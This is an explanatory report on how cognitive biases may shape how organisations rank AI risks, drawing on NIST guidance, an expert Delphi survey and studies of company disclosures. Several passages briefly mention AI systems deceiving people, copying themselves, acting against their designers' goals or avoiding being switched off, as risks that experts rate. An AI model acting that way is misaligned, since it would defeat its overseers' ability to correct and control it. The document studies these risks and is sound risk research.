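# How cognitive biases shape organisational prioritisation of AI risks

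## How organisations rank risks, and what counts as a bias

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems face more risks than they have the money and staff to treat. A hospital with a diagnostic model, for example, has to decide which possible failures to work on this year. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people judge uncertain events with mental shortcuts, which sometimes push judgement in a predictable direction. A cognitive bias is a systematic, directional departure of judgement from a stated standard, such as probability theory. Biases could lead an organisation to rank an AI risk higher or lower for reasons unrelated to how serious it is. Most of the evidence for these biases comes from experiments on individuals, and very little of it concerns organisations deciding about AI, so the case that they influence those decisions rests largely on inference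 from other fields.

### From noticing a risk to choosing a response

Risk management usually starts when someone notices that something could go wrong and enters it in the risk register, the organisation's list of identified risks with a rating, an owner and a planned response for each. Someone then estimates how likely the event is and how much harm it would do. Managers rank the entries, often with a grid of likelihood and impact categories, and decide what to do about each. Early mistakes affect the later steps, because a risk that nobody notices never gets an estimate, and careful ranking cannot correct a bad estimate.

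The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has written a version of this process for AI. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping is roughly noticing, measuring is estimating, and managing covers both ranking and response. Governing supplies the policies and responsibilities behind the other three. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and advises organisations to treat the highest risks most urgently. Where a system presents catastrophic risks, it advises them to stop development or deployment until they can manage those risks. Ranking does not replace this threshold, because a company can rank its risks correctly and still continue a project that it should have stopped.

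The companion guidance, NIST's *Manage*, allows organisations to set priorities by impact, by likelihood, or by the resources and methods they have. A team may therefore properly treat a moderate risk first because it already has a fix. An organisation can avoid a risk by dropping the system or feature that creates it, mitigate it by lowering its probability or its harm, transfer it through insurance or a contract, or accept it, in which case NIST wants the acceptance on record. It can also defer a recognised risk, leaving it untreated for now without anyone making a reasoned decision to accept it. Acceptance and deferral look the same from outside because nothing happens in either case, but when a risk is accepted, someone has weighed it and can give the reasons.

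NIST leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, meaning its readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Two firms with identical risk estimates can therefore make different choices without either being mistaken. What counts as an AI risk can also change for political reasons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), and the revision is under way.

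### A bank with an AI agent

Suppose a bank runs an AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as produce text. The agent answers customers' questions and can move money. The bank has identified three risks for the coming year, and for each one it could buy a mitigation that costs $0.2m and halves that risk's probability. The numbers are invented. Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause.

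| Risk (invented figures) | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected loss | Saving from mitigation | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong answers to customers | 0.9 | $0.2m | $0.18m | $0.09m | −$0.11m |
| B: a leak of customer data | 0.1 | $5m | $0.5m | $0.25m | +$0.05m |
| C: a runaway series of wrong payments | 0.005 | $200m | $1m | $0.5m | +$0.3m |

C has the highest expected loss, followed by B and then A. Only B and C are worth paying to treat, although A is the one staff will see almost every year.

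Some of these conclusions are more sensitive to the probability estimates than others. Mitigating A would not pay even if wrong answers were certain, since halving a certain loss of $0.2m saves only $0.1m. Mitigating B pays only if its probability is above 0.08, which is close to the estimate of 0.1. Mitigating C pays if its probability is above 0.002, or one year in 500. An analyst who puts C at 0.001 will therefore leave it untreated, which is correct on that estimate. Experience would take a very long time to settle the disagreement, because ten years without a runaway payment are about 95% likely if the true probability is 0.005 and about 99% likely if it is 0.001.

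Expected loss also ignores whether an organisation could survive the loss. It treats a 0.005 chance of losing $200m as equal to a certain bill for $1m. A bank with $150m of capital can pay the bill, but a $200m loss would ruin it, leaving no later years in which good and bad luck could average out. The psychologist Lola Lopes made a related point in 1981, recounted in *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024). She argued that choosing for the short run differs from choosing for the long run. A person might refuse a single coin toss that wins $2,000 or loses $1,000, but accept a hundred such tosses. The expected gain is $500 a toss either way, but over a hundred tosses the chance of ending with a loss falls from one half to less than one in a thousand. Amos Tversky and Maya Bar-Hillel defended standard theory against her, and the theory does have a partial answer, because unlike plain expected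 loss it can give a ruinous loss more weight than its money value.

The other omission is harm to people outside the organisation. The $5m for a data leak is what the leak costs the bank. It includes customers' losses only if a court, a regulator or the bank's own policy makes the bank count them. NIST points out that residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment, falls directly on users and affected communities. A ranking can be sound for the bank's shareholders and poor for its customers even if nobody has misjudged a probability, and the two groups would then be disagreeing about whose losses count.

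### Heuristics, and the standards a judgement can fail

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a quick judgement from part of the evidence, often well enough. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes three. People judge how likely something is to belong to a class by how much it resembles a typical member (representativeness). They judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind (availability). And they estimate quantities by starting from an initial number and adjusting too little (anchoring). The paper compares these heuristics to judging distance by blur. A blurred object is usually farther away than a sharp one, so blur is a useful cue, but on a hazy day it makes people overestimate distances. Heuristics likewise lead to errors in a consistent direction, because people apply the same rule when it works and when it doesn't.

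Calling a judgement an error requires a standard, and the most familiar one is probability theory. In one experiment that applied this standard, participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from 100 professionals, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. One group was told that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other was told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone is an engineer equal the odds in the pool multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the sketch. Both groups read the same sketches, so their odds should have differed by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, but they barely differed. With no sketch, participants correctly answered 0.7 and 0.3. With a sketch written to be uninformative, both groups answered 0.5, ignoring the base rate, which is how often an event or type has occurred in a relevant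 class of cases.

Another standard is consistency across descriptions, which means that equivalent questions should get equivalent answers. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, people gave a value they were 90% sure was too low, or one they were 90% sure was too high. A second group saw the median values and gave the odds that each was too low, or too high. Consistent answers would have been odds of 9 to 1, but the second group's median was 3 to 1.

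As a third test, the same study compared both groups' estimates with observed frequencies. Events that the first group had in effect given a 10% chance turned out to be true 24% of the time, so that group was overconfident. The second group was underconfident, giving an average probability of 34% to events that were true 26% of the time. The way of asking the question had changed the direction of the error, which should worry an organisation that collects probability estimates from its staff.

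Probability judgements can be internally consistent and still be biased. A gambler who believes that a run of heads makes tails more likely can hold a coherent set of probabilities that conflicts with his own belief that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. Tversky and Kahneman wanted judgements to fit everything a person knows, and they conceded that no simple formal test for this exists. They also distinguished their biases from wishful thinking and from distortion by rewards, since several of the errors persisted when people were paid for correct answers. This distinction matters inside a company, where a manager who rates C as negligible because treating it would delay a launch may know the real estimate and be responding to an incentive.

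### When a shortcut is the better policy

Gigerenzer, the most persistent critic of this programme, thinks it often judges decisions by the wrong standard. He reserves the word "risk" for situations like roulette, where all the outcomes and their probabilities are known. Under ambiguity, only the outcomes are known. Under uncertainty, in his sense, nobody can list all the outcomes in advance, so assigning probabilities to them means little. Leonard Savage, who set out the axioms of subjective expected utility theory, thought it ridiculous to apply the theory where unforeseen events could happen. Gigerenzer argues that most important decisions in organisations are made under uncertainty, where a good rule of thumb can beat calculation.

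The statistical reason is the trade-off between bias and variance. A model's average squared error in prediction is the sum of its squared bias, its variance and some noise that no model can remove. A complex model can follow almost any pattern, so its bias is low, but when data are scarce its estimates vary widely from sample to sample. A crude rule errs consistently in one direction, but its estimates vary little, so its total error can be smaller when data are scarce. In *Taking Uncertainty Seriously*, a Bank of England paper, Aikman, Galesic, Gigerenzer and colleagues (2014) found that simple methods sometimes beat complex ones for setting banks' capital requirements, especially where data were few or extreme losses relatively common. Simple indicators also often did better than complex ones at predicting which banks failed in the global financial crisis.

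Some of the classic errors shrink when the experiment changes, too. The experimenters had made up the sketches of engineers and lawyers rather than drawing them at random. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues let participants draw descriptions from an actual urn, the participants paid attention to the base rate and the error largely disappeared. Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, warns against the tendency to see systematic bias where there is only random error or no verifiable error. He adds that people can use talk of bias to excuse bad conduct. For example, Deutsche Bank's research arm blamed the 2008 crisis on 17 cognitive biases, and the bank later agreed to pay $7.2 billion over its own part in it. Botzen, Thepaut and Banerjee (2025), in *Kahneman's Insights for Climate Risks*, note that several studies behind Kahneman's popular 2011 book used samples that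 were too small, a criticism Kahneman accepted.

The objection is good, but it does not justify just any shortcut a risk committee uses. Gigerenzer's successes come from explicit rules tested on new data. Such a test is possible for bank failures because there have been enough of them. Nobody has a comparable set of cases involving runaway payment agents, so neither the formula nor the rule of thumb has a track record for a risk like C. That weakens confidence in the $1m figure but provides no tested alternative.

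A low priority is therefore not in itself evidence of bias. The bank might leave C untreated because it estimates a lower probability, because the mitigation costs more than it appears to from outside, or because it has bought insurance. NIST says that a low-risk use may merit a lower priority, and that trying to eliminate every risk wastes scarce resources. Companies and outside experts rank AI risks differently, but that difference alone does not show which of them is wrong. Evidence of bias would have to look more like the experiments above. For example, a committee might rate C differently when the same facts are worded differently, or its estimates might fall consistently below the observed rate over many cases.

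### Why AI risks are hard to judge

Those tests are hard to apply to judgements about AI risks, which are themselves hard to make. A base rate needs a class of comparable cases, and a recently deployed agent has few. Those cases also go out of date because a system's performance can drift after deployment. NIST warns that some risks are latent and grow as systems adapt, and that laboratory measurements may not match what happens in real use. Gigerenzer notes that Bayes' rule depends on a world stable enough for the past to be a guide. A year without recorded incidents for one version of a model may be a poor guide to the risks of the next version.

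The causes of AI risks are technical and often opaque, and they may sit in another company's product. A bank that buys its agent from a developer may never learn how the developer measured risk, and the developer may not know that the bank has let the agent move money. AI systems also have many parts, any of which can fail, and Tversky and Kahneman report that people tend to underestimate risks with this structure. In one study, participants could bet on an event with a probability of 0.50 or on drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a probability of 0.52. Most chose the first bet, because they focused on the small chance of each draw and did not combine the chances across all seven. Harm to outsiders adds to the problem, since the people hurt may not be users and may have no obvious way to tell the organisation. NIST cautions that failing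 to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

Experience should help people judge some risks. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman, a sceptic of expert intuition, and Klein, an admirer of it, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot infections before blood tests detected them, but experts making long-range political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Skill can also vary within a job. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable, for example, may be much worse at detecting fraud. Kahneman and Klein did not write about AI, but the bank's case seems to fit. Its staff see wrong answers all the time and can learn what precedes them. They have probably never seen a runaway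 series of payments, and they cannot tell from their confidence that they lack skill at judging that risk, because a hunch feels the same with or without skill behind it.

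## Which AI risks companies acknowledge and which experts rate as severe

Companies keep their risk registers private, so outsiders can't check whether they rank AI risks the way the bank in the example should. The closest they can get is to compare the risks that experts consider most severe with those that companies mention in public. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland did this in 2026 and found no clear relation between the two. Bias could produce this mismatch, but so could several other factors, and the expert ratings and company disclosures both have faults.

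### What the experts judged

The expert ratings come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, which is a survey in which experts can revise their ratings over several rounds. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. They first rated the risks in September 2025. In October and again in November, they could revise their ratings after seeing the spread of answers and the anonymous reasons behind them. About four in five participants completed all three rounds.

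The experts rated 24 risks that researchers had earlier distilled from 74 published frameworks. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible equivalent such as the global collapse of democracy. Severe harm, one level down, meant up to a million deaths or losses of $100 million to $10 billion.

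They did this under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. With business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

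- dangerous capabilities, meaning AI systems able to deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, for example (21.5% chance of catastrophe)
- competitive dynamics, meaning developers or states racing each other at the expense of safety (16.6%)
- weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%)
- power centralisation, meaning the concentration of power in whoever controls advanced AI (18.0%)
- false information (12.8%)

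The experts expected pragmatic mitigations to make every risk less severe, but they still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks and at 5% or more for all of them. They thought mitigations would help a good deal with racing, lowering its chance of catastrophe to 7%, while the chance for dangerous capabilities would still be 12%.

The risks overlap, so their probabilities cannot be combined as if they were independent. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, assuming independence would put the chance of at least one at about 85%. The researchers did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from the separate figures.

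The experts also rated, on scales from 1 to 5, who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. Users and other people affected by AI mostly got a 4 or 5 for vulnerability and no more than about 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose models got a 4 or 5 for responsibility and usually a 3 or 4 for vulnerability. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also got high ratings for responsibility. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, calls this mismatch the "responsibility gap". Aviation and medicine have the same gap, but mandatory standards and liability push manufacturers in those fields to protect passengers and patients. The researchers argue that the equivalents for AI are new or missing. A developer may therefore leave much of the harm that falls on others out of its own ranking of risks.

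### What the companies acknowledge

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 picked at random from the next 900. They gathered 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for passages about AI. A language model sorted the passages, and a human reviewer then decided which of the same 24 risks each company had acknowledged. A company only had to recognise that a risk existed or was relevant, and one sentence in a promotional e-book could be enough.

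Even so, 32% of the top 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk. For the top 1,000, the researchers estimate 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%. On average, a top-100 company acknowledged about three of the 24 risks. Five risks made up over half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. The table lists those five alongside the risks experts rated most severe and AI misalignment, in which systems act against the goals of their designers or users.

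| Risk | Experts' chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | Top 100 companies acknowledging it | The 13 general-purpose developers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 54% | 4% | 31% |
| Competitive dynamics | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| False information | 52% | 16% | 46% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50% | 35% | 62% |
| Power centralisation | 50% | 0% | 0% |
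| Loss of privacy | 44% | 26% | 69% |
| Discrimination | 39% | 41% | 85% |
| AI misalignment | 39% | 2% | 15% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 37% | 25% | 69% |
| Fraud and scams | 36% | 29% | 46% |

Across 23 risks, the rank correlation between severity and acknowledgement (Spearman's rho) was −0.16, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 opposite ones. The team left out the welfare of AI systems because the experts had interpreted that question inconsistently. The 95% interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28, which counts against a close match but leaves open whether companies favour the less severe risks, lean slightly towards the severe ones, or do neither. The experts' ratings also fell within a fairly narrow range, from 29% for toxic content to 54% for dangerous capabilities, so a little noise in the ratings could hide a real relationship.

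The contrast between discrimination and misalignment is harder to attribute to chance. Of the 13 general-purpose developers, 11 acknowledged discrimination and 2 acknowledged misalignment. The experts gave the two risks almost exactly the same chance of severe or catastrophic harm, and held these developers slightly more responsible for misalignment (4.9 out of 5) than for discrimination (4.6). Neither severity nor responsibility can therefore explain the difference in acknowledgement.

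The choice of companies and documents probably widens this gap. The 13 "developers" include Apple, Samsung, AMD and China Mobile, and only three (Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba) had general-purpose AI as their primary role. The team also excluded model cards, the reports on individual models in which developers often describe tests for deception and similar behaviour. The sample did include corporate ethics policies, a natural place to mention discrimination.

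Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk when the experts rated their sector as more vulnerable to it. For each extra point of vulnerability on the five-point scale, a top-100 company was 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge the risk (interval 4.0 to 10.8). For example, about half of the financial companies acknowledged AI-enabled fraud, against 29% of the top 100 overall. Some of this link may only reflect that technology firms write more about AI. The experts rated the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, as extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and its companies acknowledged 7.1 risks on average. Even when the experts rated a sector as extremely vulnerable to a risk, its companies did not acknowledge that risk 77% of the time. Still, the link is in the direction one would expect from sensible risk management, and it would be hard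 to explain if companies simply ignored their own situation.

The researchers found no such link with responsibility. This is weak evidence about companies that deploy AI, because the experts rated them highly responsible for almost everything (3.7 to 4.7 out of 5), leaving too little variation to reveal a link. Providers of computing infrastructure are a better test because their responsibility ratings ranged from 2.4 to 4.8. They acknowledged discrimination slightly more often than environmental harm (48% against 40%), although the experts rated them about the least responsible for discrimination and the most responsible for environmental harm.

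### What a company's silence can mean

None of this measures priority directly. A risk counts as acknowledged whether it is at the top of a company's register or appears once in a brochure, and a company may be working hard on a risk it has never mentioned. Of the top 100 companies, 71 described at least one AI mitigation but only 68 acknowledged any AI risk, so at least three described safeguards without naming a risk. Research on environmental reporting has found that companies sometimes disclose a problem instead of changing what they do about it. Before publishing the AI risk data, the researchers emailed 173 of the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, and only 16 replied.

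The documents' legal purposes also affect what they include. American listed companies must use their annual filings to report risks that are material to the company, which can differ from the risks AI poses to everyone else. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined over 30,000 of these filings from more than 7,000 companies. The share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though many of the statements were generic. Because reporting grew so quickly, some of the omissions in early 2026 were probably due to delay.

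The passages often describe AI as a threat to the company. PepsiCo is counted under weapons and cyberattacks because it warns that AI may help hackers write malware, which it lists among its own cybersecurity risks. T-Mobile gives a similar warning. These warnings count the same as a statement about biological weapons, so the 35% in the table overstates how many companies were thinking of the mass harm that worried the experts. Disney and Qualcomm likewise appear under the devaluation of human creativity because they wrote about who owns the rights to AI-generated work. Discrimination fits this pattern less well. The software company SAP, for instance, described hiring software that could reproduce the biases of past recruiters, which would harm job applicants, although an employer may also face a lawsuit.

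The sample contains only listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares gives an idea of what is missing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Some of it concerns AI systems that take harmful actions at scale without human intervention, which is close to what the experts meant by misalignment.

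Even Anthropic's IPO filing presents harms from AI as risks to its business. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) reported that the company warned its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational damage that hurt its business. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little on the risks to the public and argues for a second prospectus covering them. Anthropic also presents its share sale as a step towards reducing AI's dangers, so its candour may not be typical of unlisted developers. Still, the 15% figure for misalignment comes from a group that is missing several of the companies most likely to discuss misalignment.

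Some of the severe risks are also beyond any single company's control. Nestlé cannot stop AI developers from racing each other, so leaving the subject out of its annual report seems reasonable. Developers have less excuse because they are the ones racing, and the experts rated their responsibility at 4.8 out of 5. None of the 13 developers acknowledged the risk. In the whole sample, only Wolters Kluwer, an information company, did so, warning that "some vendors may be tempted to cut corners" to stay competitive.

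### How far to trust the experts

The experts estimated harm to the world, while companies mostly write about harm to themselves, so their lists can differ without either being wrong. The experts also did not say how much it would cost to reduce each risk. As in the bank example, a company needs to know that cost as well as the severity to decide which risk to treat first.

The probabilities also warrant caution. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no demonstrated record of accurate forecasting, and people worried about AI may be more willing to take such a survey. They rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, so 34 people rated environmental harm, while up to 163 rated some other risks. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records did. They also note that forecasting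 tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%. However, one tournament required 800 million deaths, rather than one million, for an event to count as a catastrophe, so this difference in definition could explain much of the gap between the tournament and survey estimates. The panel's estimates were within a factor of ten of those from a forecasting platform, which is loose agreement.

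The definition of catastrophe also covers events as different as a million deaths and a loss of $20 billion a year, which would reach the $100 billion threshold in five years. One expert thought it would be hard to keep the annual cost of biased AI decisions below $20 billion with ordinary safeguards. The finding about 18 of 24 risks is easier to believe, and less alarming, if some of those risks could meet the definition through financial losses alone.

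The experts may be subject to the same biases as the companies. When the researchers let everyone name three top concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth on severity. The researchers suggest that vividness may have influenced people judging risks outside their own field. They also concede that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the catastrophic level than a gradual social change, which would push weapons and cyberattacks up the ranking.

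The five most severe risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, and the intervals around their estimated chances of catastrophe overlap, so the panel's exact ranking is unreliable. The panel is more useful as evidence that informed people take seriously some risks that most large companies never mention.

### Explanations that compete with bias

Anyone who blames cognitive bias for this pattern has to show that it does better than the ordinary explanations, or adds something to them. There are at least six:

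- Companies report what threatens their own finances and leave out harm to others. The passages on hackers and copyright fit this well.
- They leave out what they cannot control. This works for a food company and the AI race, but not for the developers in it.
- They have considered the experts' view and think the probabilities are lower. Public documents contain almost nothing that could test this.
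- They recognise a risk but have incentives to say or do little about it.
- Their disclosures lag behind their practice. Repeating the study in a year or two would help to show how much of the silence was delay.
- Law and custom have already told them which risks to look for. Discrimination in hiring was illegal in many countries long before anyone used AI for it, so companies had staff and policies ready for the subject.

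Availability and established law could each explain the contrast between discrimination and misalignment, which is the most promising evidence of bias. Experts rated the two risks as about equally severe, but most managers have probably heard of a biased hiring tool, and fewer could describe a misaligned system. Established law predicts the same contrast, and the company documents cannot separate the two explanations. Separating them would take an experiment in which people judge the same risk under the same legal duties, and researchers vary only how easily people can recall an example.

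## How remembered and easily pictured incidents set priorities

Availability is the shortcut of judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. It could push a risk up an organisation's list after a single well-publicised incident. Suppose one bank's AI agent leaks customer data and the story stays in the news for a week. When another bank's risk committee discusses data leaks, its members remember the story at once and take this as a sign that such leaks are common. The shortcut often works, because people usually find frequent events easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something else, such as heavy press coverage, makes an event memorable. The classic experiments on availability used names, letters and causes of death. The evidence about AI risks is more recent and only partially supports the idea.

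### From ease of recall to judged frequency

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) played people recordings of 39 names. Each recording had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. One group of listeners wrote down the names they could remember, recalling on average 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. A second group only judged whether the recording had more men or more women, and 80 of these 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Although they had just heard every name, they seem to have relied on the ones they remembered better.

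A better-known study from the same paper is weaker evidence. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people chose the first position, although all five letters are more common in the third. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that words beginning with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place. However, most consonants are more common in the first position, and the study used five of the only eight that are more common in the third. Anyone who went by the usual pattern would have got all five wrong without relying on recall. The study also did not measure how easily the words came to mind.

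Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, applied the idea to causes of death, a subject closer to risk management. They gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, pairs of causes and asked which killed more people in the United States. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. Most of the students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

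Other students estimated the yearly deaths from each cause, overestimating rare causes and underestimating common ones. Even allowing for that pattern, their figures were too high for floods, tornadoes and car accidents, and too low for diabetes, asthma and tuberculosis. To look for a source of these errors, the researchers checked 184 days of the local newspaper. It had reported no deaths from diabetes, and 9.6 times as many from homicide as from suicide, although suicide was more common. How often the newspaper reported a cause correlated at just under 0.6 with how far the students overestimated it, and only weakly with how many people it killed. This does not prove that the coverage caused the errors, since the same kinds of death may interest both editors and readers.

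The researchers warned one group of students that publicity and memorable details could distort their answers, and asked them to resist the effect. That group did no better than students who received no warning.

Still, the estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true death rates on a logarithmic scale, and people could generally pick the deadlier of two causes when it killed at least twice as many people as the other. A company that ranked its AI risks this accurately would get the large differences right but make mistakes among risks of similar size, which are probably the subject of the difficult decisions in most risk registers.

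### Fading memories, dread and repetition

If people judge a risk by how easily they remember it, their concern should fade as the memory does. Flood insurance purchases in the United States fit this prediction. The economist Justin Gallagher found that the number of policies jumped in the year after a large flood and then fell steadily back to its old level. Purchases also rose about a third as much in places that had not flooded but shared a television market with the flooded area, so seeing the flood on television seems to have been enough to make some people buy insurance.

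People also judge how risky something is partly by whether they like it, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. In experiments, people who learned that a technology had large benefits then rated its risks lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. A team that is proud of its new agent might rate all of its risks as low for the same reason.

Paul Slovic, one of the researchers on the causes-of-death study, found that two groups of qualities explained much of how the public rated hazards. One was dread, which people felt towards hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic or fatal. The other was how unknown a hazard seemed, which was highest for those that were new, invisible or slow to do harm. People wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded, while experts' ratings followed the expected number of deaths more closely. Dread can still reflect reasonable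 values that expected deaths leave out, such as the view that it is worse for a thousand people to die at once than separately, or to die from a danger they never agreed to.

A group can make an availability effect stronger than it would be in any one member. In what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. Some go along with it because doubting it would look bad. If five members of a risk committee mention the same data leak, the committee may feel that it has five pieces of evidence when it has only one.

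### AI risks that are hard to picture

Some AI risks have no incidents to remember. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge such events by trying to imagine how they could happen, and treat them as impossible or very unlikely if no plausible story comes to mind. They also suggested that people tend to consider only simple stories in which one or two things change. They did not test these ideas, but the ideas would matter for a risk like C, the runaway series of wrong payments at the bank. That failure might happen only if an agent misread an instruction and someone had raised a payment limit months earlier for another purpose, a combination few people would think of unprompted.

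The nearest evidence on how AI developers rank risks comes from Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *We are not Future-ready*. Between June and August 2024, they interviewed 25 people in Europe who build AI systems or integrate them into products. (Google partly funded the study and employs three of its six authors.) The developers put five kinds of privacy risk in order of how urgently someone should address them:

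- misuse, for example making deepfakes or impersonating a relative
- poor management of the data used to train a model
- memorisation, where a model stores pieces of its training data and later reveals them
- unintended use of the sensitive information that people type into a system
- inference and inversion attacks, in which someone queries a model to work out what was in its training data

| Privacy risk | Ranked 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Average rank |
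|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2.72 |
| Data management | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2.76 |
| Memorisation and leakage | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 3.00 |
| Unintended use of prompts and user data | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3.24 |
| Inference and inversion attacks | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3.28 |

The order of the averages means very little. If all 25 developers had ranked the risks at random, averages at least this far apart would have appeared about 60% of the time. The developers produced 23 different orderings, which is also about what chance would give. If a company asked one of these developers to rank its privacy risks, the answer would depend heavily on which one it asked.

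The developers' explanations are more informative, and they fit the availability heuristic. Many found misuse the most tangible risk and could describe how a political deepfake or a fake call from a relative would hurt someone. They were vaguer about inference and inversion attacks, which Klymenko and colleagues suggest may have made those attacks seem less urgent. Some developers who ranked a risk highly also recounted a recent incident of that kind.

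Most of the other reasons, however, would belong in any sensible ranking. Some developers ranked the attacks low because they take skill to carry out and are therefore less likely. Others ranked risks low if they already had good solutions, or ranked poor data management high because it leads to other privacy problems. Context also mattered, since a system open to the public will attract more attackers than one inside a company. The tangibility of misuse is also hard to separate from its seriousness, because the developers were often thinking about harms beyond privacy, such as propaganda. The interviews therefore show that developers mention recent incidents and vivid examples, but not how much these affect their rankings, and people may not know what influenced them anyway.

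A survey of AI experts gives some idea of how unfamiliar the more abstract risks are. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, mostly from academic machine learning researchers. Field asked how well they knew instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Risk managers at ordinary companies are unlikely to know it better than machine learning researchers do. That makes it a little more plausible that companies rarely mention misalignment because few of their staff can picture it.

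Experts who knew less about instrumental convergence were more likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic AI risks (the correlation between familiarity and agreement was −0.23). Among those who knew little about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 41% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the subject. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than from disagreement with it.

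The correlation is too weak and ambiguous to establish that. A correlation of −0.23 means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The influence could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Occupation is another likely explanation. About one in ten respondents worked on AI safety, and most of them came through the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They knew the terms and strongly rejected the idea that the risks are overstated, so this small group could have produced much of the correlation. Knowing a technical term is also different from being able to picture a disaster, which is what availability is about.

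Field's survey included an experiment that randomly assigned each expert one of four readings, including a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and an ordinary magazine article that did not mention catastrophe. None of the readings changed people's views much, and the vivid scenario had about as little effect as the magazine article. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But it does not support the idea that sceptical experts would worry more if given a clear picture of what could go wrong.

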